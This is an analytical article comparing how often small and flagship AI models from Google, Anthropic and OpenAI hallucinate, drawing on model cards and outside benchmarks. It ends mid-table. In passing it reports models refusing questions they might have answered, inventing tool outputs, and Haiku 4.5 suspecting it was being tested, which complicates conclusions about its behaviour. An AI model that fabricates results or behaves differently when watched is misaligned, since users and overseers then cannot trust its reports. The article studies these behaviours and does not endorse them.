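Google stopped including these tests in its cards for small Gemini models after March 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, has results for coding, computer use, long documents and reasoning, but not for SimpleQA Verified or FACTS. The same is true of *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), both from July. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, has results from 18 tests, none of which measures hallucination. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, lists test areas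 ranging from coding to scientific reasoning, but not factuality.

Google still warns in the model cards for 3.5 Flash-Lite and for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash that the models may hallucinate. It also recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite for document processing and search, two uses that the FACTS suite was designed to test. The results closest to FACTS in the later cards measure how well the models find and understand information. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 34.0% on a test of expert questions about PDF documents, compared with 22.0% for 3.6 Flash. These scores do not show how often the models add claims that the documents do not support.

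Google based each of these models on an earlier one, but the earlier models' results are a poor guide to the later models' hallucination rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite derives from 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it may have similar recall, but further training can change both what a model recalls and how often it guesses. Buyers of the later Flash models have to rely on outside testers for hallucination rates.

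Google DeepMind's list of model cards, last updated with an entry from November 5, 2026, has no card for a small Gemini 4 model. Its only Gemini 4 card is for Argon. On November 18, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported the release of Gemini 4 Neon and compared it with an earlier model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Unlike "Flash" and "Flash-Lite", the names "Neon" and "Carbon" don't show whether the models are in the small tier.

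## October 2025 onwards: Anthropic's Claude Haiku

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 without publishing any measure of how often it gets facts wrong. Five months later, Google tested it on SimpleQA Verified and reported 5.5% accuracy. This very low score doesn't show that Haiku makes many false statements.

### The Haiku 4.5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 has sections on harmful requests, bias, attacks on AI agents, alignment, cheating on tests and dangerous weapons, but none on factual recall. Its section on "reasoning faithfulness" covers whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, not whether a summary sticks to its source document.

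The card's main evidence on honesty comes from an automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held 830 test conversations with Haiku, trying to draw out bad behavior, and then graded them. One score measures "user deception", which Anthropic defines as unprompted intentional deception, and another measures "sycophancy", which covers excessive praise and agreement with bad ideas. Neither covers unintentional factual errors, such as giving the wrong year for an award, so a model could do well on both and still hallucinate often.

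In the launch post, Anthropic called Haiku 4.5 "our safest model yet" because its overall rate of misaligned behavior was significantly lower than those of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. "Safest" did not refer to factual accuracy. Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, where it was unsure whether Haiku really behaved better than Sonnet 4.5 because Haiku had speculated in 9% of the conversations that it might be in a test.

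The card also includes results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about a short scenario. In the ambiguous version, the scenario leaves out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is that the answer is unknown. The disambiguated version includes that information.

| Accuracy | Answer missing from the text | Answer in the text |
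|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 90.7% |

Haiku 4.5 was better than its predecessor at recognizing when the text didn't contain the answer to a question, but worse at answering correctly when it did. It got 29% of the answerable questions wrong, about three times as many as Opus 4.1. Anthropic suggested that Haiku struggled to use clear information in the text. Haiku may also have replied "unknown" too readily, which would fit its improvement on the unanswerable questions, but Anthropic didn't report those replies separately from other errors.

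### Google's 5.5% result

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Haiku 4.5 and other rivals in March 2026. Haiku had the lowest score, 5.5%. Google noted that Haiku consistently refused to answer, with replies that began "I don't have reliable information about".

Old training data cannot explain Haiku 4.5's refusals, because the answers to SimpleQA's questions were available by the end of 2023 and the model's public training data ran to February 2025. The model also showed no general tendency to refuse requests. In Anthropic's own tests, it turned down only 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 4.26% for Haiku 3.5.

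SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, so Haiku answered about 55 correctly. The accuracy score doesn't show how many of the remaining roughly 945 it got wrong and how many it declined to answer. The table shows three possible splits. The middle row assumes that Haiku answered 26% of them incorrectly and declined the rest, which is the rate Artificial Analysis (2025) found on a different test.

| Possible behavior at 5.5% accuracy | Declined | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts | Net score |
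|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines nine questions in ten | 90% | 4.5% | 45% | +1% |
| Guesses in 26% of cases when it lacks the answer | 70% | 25% | 82% | −19% |
| Never declines | 0% | 94.5% | 94.5% | −89% |

Google's note rules out the last row, but the word "consistently" is too vague to show which of the other two rows applies. Either the share of questions declined or the share answered wrongly would show this, since each can be calculated from the other once the accuracy is known.

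That extra number would measure how often Haiku makes false statements, but not how much it can recall. Haiku may have declined a question because it had no plausible answer, or because it had one but with too little confidence. A tester could distinguish these cases by asking the declined questions again and requiring a best guess. Getting 2% of them right would mean that Haiku had declined almost no questions it could answer, while 20% would mean that its first score left out much of what it could recall.

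The settings may also have affected the result. By default, Google ran rival models at their maximum reasoning setting, whereas Haiku 4.5 replies quickly unless the user turns on extended thinking. A customer who leaves extended thinking off might see a different mix of answers and refusals.

### What declining costs

Haiku 4.5 probably gave up some right answers to avoid errors, as Claude 3 Haiku had in 2024. Suppose it declined 70 questions in 100 and could have answered 12 of them correctly. Those 12 would bring its score about level with GPT-5 mini's 17.3% in Google's 2025 test. But guessing on all 70 would also add 58 wrong answers, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Few uses of a chatbot meet that condition, so on these assumptions declining was better than guessing.

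A refusal is also easier to handle than a wrong answer, because software can detect "I don't have reliable information" and send the question to a search engine or a larger model, but a false date looks just like a true one. This suits how Anthropic sells its small models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the product page for the next version, recommends using the model alongside larger ones that plan the work and hand it subtasks.

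Declining to answer is a bigger drawback for someone who has only the small model, because that person loses the right answers along with the wrong ones and has to look up things the model could have supplied. The drawback would be greater still if Haiku declined easy questions just as often. Anthropic checked for that in 2024 with a set of simple questions, which Claude 3 Haiku answered almost perfectly, but the Haiku 4.5 card includes no such check. Google's result covers only difficult questions about obscure facts.

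### Correct, incorrect and uncertain

Anthropic separates wrong answers from refusals in its own recall tests. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than Opus, Anthropic used three recall tests: 100Q-Hard, its own set of difficult questions; SimpleQA Verified; and AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis that spans 42 topics. The models had no web search, and each response counted as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Anthropic also calculated a net score for each model.

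Mythos Preview had the highest net scores. Anthropic presents the results as charts, and an unofficial summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives some of the values. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which implies it got 27.0% wrong and had a net score of +33%.

Anthropic took the higher net scores as a sign of better calibration, but a model can also raise its net score by knowing more. When Mythos Preview lacked the right answer on 100Q-Hard, it gave a wrong one about 68% of the time. A model that guessed equally often but had the 41% accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 would have a net score of only +1%, 32 points below Mythos Preview's, entirely because it knew less. The three separate shares are therefore more useful than the net score alone.

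Mythos Preview guessed much less when Anthropic tested it on ECLeKTic, a Google set of questions in 12 languages. Each question came from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages when Google built the set, and the model also had to answer translations into the other 11. It was unsure about 55.2% of questions and wrong on 12.1%, according to the unofficial summary. It therefore guessed wrongly in 18% of the cases where it lacked the answer, compared with 68% on 100Q-Hard. Haiku's guessing rate could vary just as much between tests, so the middle row of the earlier table is only a rough estimate.

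### Haiku and Sonnet compared with larger models

These recall tests included Haiku 4.5. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives it 6.5%, apparently for correct answers, in a caption that covers both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. It is unclear which test the 6.5% is for, but that figure is less than a tenth of Mythos Preview's score on either. If it is for SimpleQA Verified, it is close to Google's 5.5%. The summary doesn't give the share of questions that Haiku got wrong.

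The summary has more figures for Sonnet, Anthropic's middle tier between Haiku and Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the company's Opus and Mythos classes as more capable. A small gap between Sonnet and Opus therefore doesn't show how far behind Haiku is.

On 100Q-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 39.2% of the questions correctly, Opus 4.6 answered 41%, and Mythos Preview answered 60.1%. If the test still has 100 questions, as it did in 2024, chance could easily explain the gap between Sonnet and Opus, but it is much less likely to explain the 21-point gap between Sonnet and Mythos Preview. On SimpleQA Verified, Mythos Preview scored 70.2%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the earlier models, about 46%, so Sonnet 4.6 cannot have scored higher than that.

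These figures need some care because they come from the unofficial summary, which is imprecise in places. For example, it describes 60.1% as nearly double 41%, when it is about 1.5 times as high. Opus 4.6 also scored lower on 100Q-Hard than the 46.5% Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic may have changed the questions or the grading since then, or the newer model may decline to answer more often.

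On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a later recall test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September. The test covered 41 subjects and allowed no web access. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. Its net result was better than Sonnet 5's but worse than that of every other Claude model tested. Anthropic reports this result only in words, so readers can't tell how far Sonnet 5.5 was behind the other models, or whether it knew less than they did or guessed more.

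### Haiku 4.5 on other tests of honesty

Anthropic included Haiku 4.5 in several other tests in the Mythos Preview card. The values below come from the unofficial summary, and higher is better in every column.

| April 2026 | Consistent about false premises | Honest under pressure | Did not invent results from a missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 89.1% | – |
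| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 95.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 90.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 95.4% | 84.8% |

The first column is the clearest sign of a weakness in the small model. Anthropic asked about things that do not exist, such as an invented theory. It first asked directly whether the theory existed, and separately asked how people typically apply it. A model failed if it rejected the theory in reply to the first question but answered the second as if the theory were real. Haiku 4.5 failed about 43% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 24%. A model that declines obscure questions can therefore still accept a user's mistaken assumption, and chatbot users often make such assumptions.

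The second column is from MASK, a public test of whether pressure can make a model state something it believes to be false. Haiku 4.5 tied for first place with Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Later in the year, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5.5 resisted this pressure more often than Opus 5.5, a higher-tier model. A model can do well on MASK while knowing very little, because the test compares its statements with its beliefs, not with the facts.

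The third column shows the rate of what Anthropic calls input hallucinations, in which a model makes things up about its own situation. Anthropic gave the models 500 requests for tasks such as running code or querying a database, without connecting the tool they needed. Earlier models often invented the tool's output. Haiku 4.5 did so, or made a similar error, in about 38% of cases, compared with 65% for Opus 4.5, the larger model with the same version number. Part of that gap may exist because Anthropic selected requests on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and Opus 4.5 may share its successor's weaknesses. The result is still relevant to buyers because Anthropic markets Haiku for work with tools.

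### Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, the next Haiku model, on October 7, 2026. In the launch announcement, Anthropic compared it with Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and, "for reference", Sonnet 5.5. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Haiku 5.5 scored 1620, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5, 1437 for Luna and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5.

The Transparency Hub's summary of the Haiku 5.5 system card covers elections, harmful requests, hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and dangerous capabilities. It has no figure for factual recall or hallucinations, although the Sonnet 5.5 summary on the same page describes results for both.

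Haiku 4.5's results are a poor substitute for Haiku 5.5's, because how often a model guesses can change greatly in one generation, as it did between o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. Haiku 5.5 is also the first Haiku that lets customers choose how much effort it uses. If effort affects how often the model declines to answer, a single hallucination rate would not describe it at every setting.

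## 2026: OpenAI's Terra and Luna, and tests built from user complaints

In October 2025, OpenAI was still using SimpleQA to report how often ChatGPT's default model got facts wrong. By May 2026, it was judging a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, partly on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to The Verge (2026). The hallucination section of the July GPT-5.6 system card uses only such conversations. It has no SimpleQA or PersonQA results, so readers can't use it to compare Terra and Luna directly with o4-mini or GPT-5 mini.

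### Tiers and versions

GPT-5.6 Sol was a flagship, but GPT-6 Sol ranks below Astra, so a comparison between the two Sols crosses tiers.

GPT-6 initially had no Terra model, but OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* lists its price per token as half that of GPT-6.1 Sol and a tenth that of Astra. Box, which sells online file storage, tells developers that GPT-5.6 Terra roughly corresponds to the "mini" models of earlier GPT-5 families. Luna, the cheapest of the three, is presumably closer to "nano".

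GPT-5.5 Instant does not fit this scheme. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 came in three levels (Pro, Thinking and Instant), while GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Instant was the fast option for everyday conversation, so comparing it with Luna measures progress between releases, not the effect of choosing a small model.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol also have two versions each. On August 6, OpenAI released new versions of both for ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent. A result for "GPT-5.6 Luna" is therefore ambiguous without the version's month.

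### The user-flagged test

For the July test, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a factual error, and removed identifying details. It scored each new model in two ways:

- The response-level hallucination rate is the share of replies that contain any factual error.
- The second measure is how often the model repeats the particular error that the user flagged.

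Suppose a user complained that a reply gave the wrong year for a treaty. If a new model gives the right year but names the wrong signatory, its reply counts as an error under the first measure but not the second.

OpenAI showed the results for Sol, Terra and Luna in a chart and wrote that larger models tend to do better than smaller ones on factuality. This reverses the SimpleQA result from a year earlier, when GPT-5 mini and nano had lower hallucination rates than the flagship because they declined to answer more than half of the questions.

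The two results are compatible. Each SimpleQA question tests one obscure fact, and a model that declines to answer makes no error. A reply in a real conversation usually contains many claims, and one false claim counts against the model. A small model that declines to name an award winner may still get a detail wrong when it explains a tax rule or compares two phones.

Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The test uses cases in which GPT-5.5 had failed, so thezvi worried that it might be biased against that model. As a check, thezvi would have added older models, but concluded that the result was probably fine.

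Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 20% of conversations, independently of each other. If a tester collects only the conversations in which the old model failed, the new model will make errors in about 20% of them, and the old one, if tested on them again, will probably make errors in far more. Selecting conversations this way makes the new model look much better, although the two are equally reliable.

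Sol's results match what such a bias would produce. Sol improved most on the second measure, which the selection affects most because a different model is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. It improved only slightly on the first measure, which counts any error. However, OpenAI describes the conversations as coming from its prior models in general, so GPT-5.5 may account for only some of the failures.

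The comparison between Sol and Luna is less prone to this problem because neither model wrote the replies users complained about. It could still be biased if one model shares more of its predecessors' weaknesses than the other.

OpenAI also tests models on more typical conversations. For the July card, it randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. It had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each one, and labeled the replies automatically. From this simulation, OpenAI predicted 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. It described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but cautioned that the model that identifies them is relatively imprecise.

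The simulation results can't substitute for a hallucination rate because OpenAI judged these behaviors by the model's written reasoning, which can reveal deliberate fabrication but not an unwitting error such as a wrong date. OpenAI also ran the simulation only for Sol, so there is no equivalent result for Terra or Luna.

### The August update

The August versions replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Paying users on the Plus and Pro plans got Sol, while Free and Go users got a new default model, evidently Luna. The answers that paying and nonpaying users read were therefore likely to differ as the two models did.

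OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, describes three sets of prompts:

- Factuality-heavy prompts represent ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. This is OpenAI's primary set.
- User-flagged failures are conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models.
- High-stakes prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A language model with web access checked the replies for errors. OpenAI measured the share of claims that were false and the share of replies with at least one false claim. It summarized the results as reductions from GPT-5.5 Instant's error rates. The last column of the table below is calculated from those reductions, and the last row comes from figures in OpenAI's announcement of the update.

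| August 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol | Luna | Luna's error rate divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | roughly 60% lower | roughly 30% lower | about 1.75 |
| User-flagged | roughly 60% lower | roughly 30% lower | about 1.75 |
| High-stakes | roughly 60% lower | over 60% lower | about 1 |
| High-stakes, replies with any error | 68% lower | 62% lower | about 1.2 |

If GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate is B, a 60% reduction leaves Sol with 0.4B and a 30% reduction leaves Luna with 0.7B. Luna's error rate is therefore 1.75 times Sol's whatever the value of B, even if the choice of prompts made GPT-5.5 Instant look worse than it was.

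The ratio is approximate because OpenAI rounded the reductions. If "roughly 60%" means 55% to 65% and "roughly 30%" means 25% to 35%, Luna's error rate on these two sets could be between 1.4 and 2.1 times Sol's.

The announcement's more exact figures show a small gap between Sol and Luna on high-stakes prompts, although the two appear tied in the card's rounded figures. For every 100 faulty replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol would give 32 and Luna 38. Errors are therefore about 19% more common with Luna than with Sol, compared with 75% more common on the other two sets.

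OpenAI does not explain why Luna did relatively well on high-stakes prompts. It may have trained Luna to be especially careful with them. Another possible reason is that much medical and legal information is widely repeated, so a small model is more likely to have stored it. In 2024, even Claude 3 Haiku answered nearly all of Anthropic's easy questions correctly, while doing badly on SimpleQA's obscure ones.

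A model can make few errors and still give a poor answer. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions, the August version of Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1 after an adjustment for length. The test covers only medicine, and it also gives credit for including useful information. Luna may have avoided false statements on high-stakes prompts but left out more of what the user needed.

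### Ratios, claims and replies

Luna's error rate is 1.75 times Sol's, but the gap in percentage points depends on GPT-5.5 Instant's rate, which is the baseline for both. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 40% of its replies, Luna would make them in 28% and Sol in 16%, a difference of 12 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 Instant's rate were 10%, Luna's would be 7% and Sol's 4%, a difference of 3 points.

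The ratio also depends on whether it compares error rates per claim or per reply. If a reply contains n claims, each with the same independent chance e of being false, the chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to replies with 20 claims, using invented error rates per claim.

| Invented example | False claims | Replies with any error |
|---|---|---|
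| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5.0% | 64% |
| Luna | 3.5% | 51% |
| Sol | 2.0% | 33% |

Luna makes 1.75 times as many false claims as Sol in this example, but only about 1.5 times as many of its replies contain an error. Sol makes 60% fewer false claims than GPT-5.5 Instant, and 48% fewer of its replies contain an error. In real replies, errors tend to cluster because one mistaken assumption can produce several false claims. This clustering brings the two measures closer together. In the card's text, OpenAI refers only to "factual error rates" and doesn't specify which measure its percentages use.

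Shorter replies can also lower the reply-level rate, because they contain fewer claims that could be false. On the main HealthBench test, replies averaged 1,922 characters for GPT-5.5 Instant, 1,567 for Luna and 1,514 for Sol. If the new models' replies to the hallucination prompts were also about a fifth shorter, that would explain part of their improvement. It would explain little of the gap between Sol and Luna, whose replies were almost the same length.

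OpenAI called Sol's improvements statistically significant but did not use the term for Luna's. Whether a 30% reduction could be due to chance depends on the number of prompts, which the card's hallucination section does not give. For example, a fall from 20% to 14% would be fairly convincing with 400 prompts for each model, but not with 200. The section also does not compare the automatic grader with human judges. The GPT-5 card included such a comparison, and the two agreed on 75% of claims.

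### OpenAI's caveats

OpenAI chose all three August sets to include situations where models are most likely to hallucinate. It warns that the rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary ChatGPT use. It says it uses difficult prompts to give researchers a sensitive measure of progress over time. OpenAI gave a similar warning about the July test, whose flagged conversations it described as especially prone to hallucination.

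The amount of reasoning may also matter. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in ChatGPT, because that setting covers the vast majority of use. It ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest setting. Its examples of safety tests are disallowed content and mental health, so it is unclear whether it also ran the hallucination tests at the lowest setting.

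If it did, the August results describe the quick replies that most people get, and a user who selects more effort might see fewer errors or a different gap. The HealthBench Professional scores give some reason to expect this. In July, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. Luna was about 5 points behind Sol then and about 10 points behind in August. The wider gap could come from a lower reasoning setting that hurt Luna more than Sol, or from the differences between the July and August versions.

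The results are also hard to connect with earlier ones. In May, The Verge quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations, evidently compared with GPT-5.3 Instant. Combining that with Luna's 30% reduction in August would give a total reduction of about 56% since GPT-5.3 Instant.

That calculation works only if the prompts, the grader and the middle model stayed the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June, and the August card's hallucination section does not identify the version used. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards for its tests of disallowed content because it changes its datasets and graders, and the same caution is sensible for this calculation.

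### GPT-6 and GPT-6.1

OpenAI again used user-flagged conversations when it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September. Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, reports claims from the launch that GPT-6 Sol came close to Astra's reliability and made about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Luna, run at higher effort levels, matched GPT-5.6 Sol.

Together, these claims imply that GPT-6 Luna made about twice as many mistakes as GPT-6 Sol, even at higher effort. The flagship, Astra, was at least slightly more reliable than GPT-6 Sol, so Luna's error rate must have been at least about twice Astra's. This estimate is rough because the claims may refer to different effort settings. At low effort, Luna would probably be further behind.

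The gap was therefore about the same size as in August, when Luna's error rate on flagged conversations was roughly 1.75 times Sol's, although both tiers had improved. The written finding on factual errors in the GPT-6 Astra card makes the gap harder to see, because it compares GPT-6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Luna rather than with the larger model of its own generation.

Luna caught up with the previous flagship in only about two months. Small models have been much slower to catch up on SimpleQA. In August 2025, GPT-5 mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, half as many as GPT-4o, a flagship from the year before. Scores on the user-flagged test probably depend less on how many obscure facts a model has stored and more on reasoning, caution or the use of sources, which developers can improve without making a model larger.

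Search may be part of the explanation. In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed Sol's greater reliability partly to better use of the sources it finds. OpenAI does not specify in the hallucination sections of the July and August cards whether the tested models could browse. If they could, a small model could look up facts it had never stored, and the results would be a poor measure of its recall.

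According to Pogorelec, Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. Only part of that saving comes from Luna's lower price per token, since Franzen lists Sol's September price at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, 40 times Luna's. Either Luna also used fewer tokens, perhaps 40% as many, or OpenAI based the comparison on Sol's higher launch price and the reduction in tokens was smaller. The tokens include hidden reasoning, so Luna's visible replies were not necessarily shorter.

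At that cost, a buyer could afford to ask Luna the same question several times and discard the answer if the replies disagree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues applied to GPT-5 uses three calls per question. With Luna, those three calls would cost about 3% as much as a single call to GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they tested only flagships, and a small model may repeat a wrong answer more consistently than a flagship.

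OpenAI's launch figures can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared the first and final versions of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the hallucination result was among the most notable changes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The company said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate.

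A variation of a few percentage points matters little when error rates are near 40%, but when they are below 10%, it could be as large as the difference between Luna and Sol.

OpenAI kept the user-flagged test in its October documents. It is the only test listed under hallucinations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update from October 7, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Neither table of contents has a heading for the factuality-heavy or high-stakes prompts. OpenAI may have stopped using the high-stakes set, the one on which Luna had nearly matched Sol.

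In a post, OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Terra as an improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra and advertised "a significant step up on factuality and coding". In the same post, OpenAI reported that Terra matched Astra on one test of professional computer work, at medium effort. That result does not show that Terra matches Astra on factual accuracy, since a model can fill in forms or turn a drawing into a 3D model without recalling much about the world.

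OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. There was no new Luna or Terra, so that generation has no small model to compare with its flagship.

### The case for and against dropping SimpleQA

User-flagged conversations are closer than SimpleQA's questions to what people ask ChatGPT. Few users need to know when a Colombian municipality was founded, and a model's score on such questions is weak evidence of whether its advice on a visa application is correct. Real conversations also require replies with several connected claims, which SimpleQA excludes by design. Private conversations are less likely than SimpleQA's public questions to end up in other developers' training data.

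The new test does not represent ordinary use either. It includes only statements that users reported as wrong, so it probably contains too few of the plausible mistakes that people believe. Some of the reported statements may have been true. Like SimpleQA, the test also overrepresents questions that older OpenAI models got wrong.

It is also less relevant to some of Luna's customers. Franzen describes Luna as an option for summarization, extraction and straightforward questions. A company that uses Luna to pull figures out of invoices needs to know how often it misreads a document or adds information that isn't in it. A test built from ChatGPT complaints may include some such errors, but it does not measure them separately, and SimpleQA does not measure them at all.

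The most important information lost in an error rate for replies is the breakdown into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which explained why GPT-5 mini had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5. Two models that each make an error in 20% of their replies would get the same score, even if one gives a correct and complete answer in the remaining 80% and the second does so in 30% and declines to answer in 50%.

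Outsiders also can't check the results, because only OpenAI can run the user-flagged test, whereas anyone can run SimpleQA on a new model and compare the score with those from 2024. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the conversations private, since they come from real users and developers could train on them if they were published.

OpenAI could still publish more about the results without revealing any user's conversation. In the GPT-5 card, it reported the number of correct claims per answer alongside the error rate. It could do the same for Terra and Luna, and add how often each model declines to answer.

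## From late 2025: outside tests of the same models

Small models also had lower accuracy than their flagships on AA-Omniscience, the main outside test of factual recall, in all ten pairs compared from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But when it lacked the right answer, the small model guessed more often than its flagship in only four of the ten pairs.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis published the test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton (24.8). The questions are closer to professional reference work than those in SimpleQA, many of which would suit a trivia quiz.

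A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or removed unclear ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the program narrowed it to Privy Council cases from 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure the set was hard enough.

Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to say when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". SimpleQA's standard prompt contains only the question, with no indication that a model may decline to answer.

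Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer of 25 to the coal coke question is graded partially correct. An admission of ignorance followed by the names of two possible people counts as not attempted, whereas SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong guess as incorrect even if it is hedged.

The test's main score is the net score, which ranges from −100 to 100. Its "hallucination rate" is the error rate when not correct, or W/(P+W+N), where P is the number of partially correct answers. If a model gets 40 questions right, 5 partially right and 45 wrong, and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 45/60, or 75%. The same answers give a rate of 45% by the measure OpenAI uses for SimpleQA.

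### Results for ten pairs

The table's figures for accuracy and for error rate when not correct come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, as of March 2026. The other two columns are calculated from those figures and don't count partially correct answers as attempts. Each cell gives the small model first and the flagship second. The results are for reasoning versions where a model has one, at high effort where Artificial Analysis lists several effort levels.

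| Small tier / flagship | Accuracy | Error rate when not correct | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / o1 | 21% / 35% | 79% / 69% | 62% / 45% | 75% / 57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini / GPT-4.1 | 18% / 24% | 82% / 80% | 68% / 60% | 79% / 71% |
| o4-mini / o3 | 25% / 38% | 80% / 87% | 60% / 54% | 71% / 58% |
| GPT-5 mini / GPT-5 | 24% / 41% | 54% / 82% | 41% / 49% | 63% / 55% |
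| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5 | 18% / 41% | 56% / 82% | 46% / 49% | 72% / 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.5 Pro | 25% / 39% | 71% / 87% | 53% / 53% | 68% / 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / 2.5 Pro | 18% / 39% | 75% / 87% | 62% / 53% | 78% / 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash / 3 Pro | 54% / 56% | 92% / 91% | 42% / 40% | 44% / 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite / 3.1 Pro | 36% / 55% | 82% / 50% | 52% / 22% | 59% / 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.5 | 17% / 46% | 26% / 60% | 22% / 32% | 55% / 42% |

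The small model did worse than the flagship in all ten pairs on accuracy, error rate among attempts and net score. It gave a larger share of wrong answers in six pairs, a smaller share in three and about the same share in one. Its error rate when not correct was higher in four pairs and lower in six. The small model's answers were therefore less reliable than the flagship's, even where it gave fewer wrong answers overall.

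o4-mini does worse than o3 on OpenAI's measure but better on Artificial Analysis' measure, only because the two measures use different denominators. It gave more wrong answers than o3 but guessed less often when it didn't have the right answer. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared with 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Flash is the exception to the usual knowledge gap. It trailed 3 Pro by only 2 points in accuracy, and its error rate when not correct was only about 1 point higher, which could be chance. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), the launch review from December, 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model tested. The lead had passed to 3 Pro by March, so the order of the two is uncertain, but both results put them close together.

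The newest pair in the table, from early 2026, has the largest gap in wrong answers, mostly because the flagship changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as 3 Pro, but it guessed on only 50% of the questions it didn't get right, down from 91% for 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google had based on the older 3 Pro, still guessed on 82%.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's flagship fell similarly later that year, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, close to the lowest of any model. The models that declined to answer most readily in 2025 were often small ones, such as Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, but the later flagships show that large models can learn to do so too.

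### Developers' figures beside outside figures

For six of the pairs, the developers also reported wrong answers separately from abstentions. OpenAI's figures come from PersonQA for o3-mini and o1 and from SimpleQA for the others, while Google's come from SimpleQA Verified. Each cell again lists the small model first.

| Small tier / flagship | Accuracy, developer | Accuracy, Artificial Analysis | Wrong-answer share, developer | Wrong-answer share, Artificial Analysis |
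|---|---|---|---|---|
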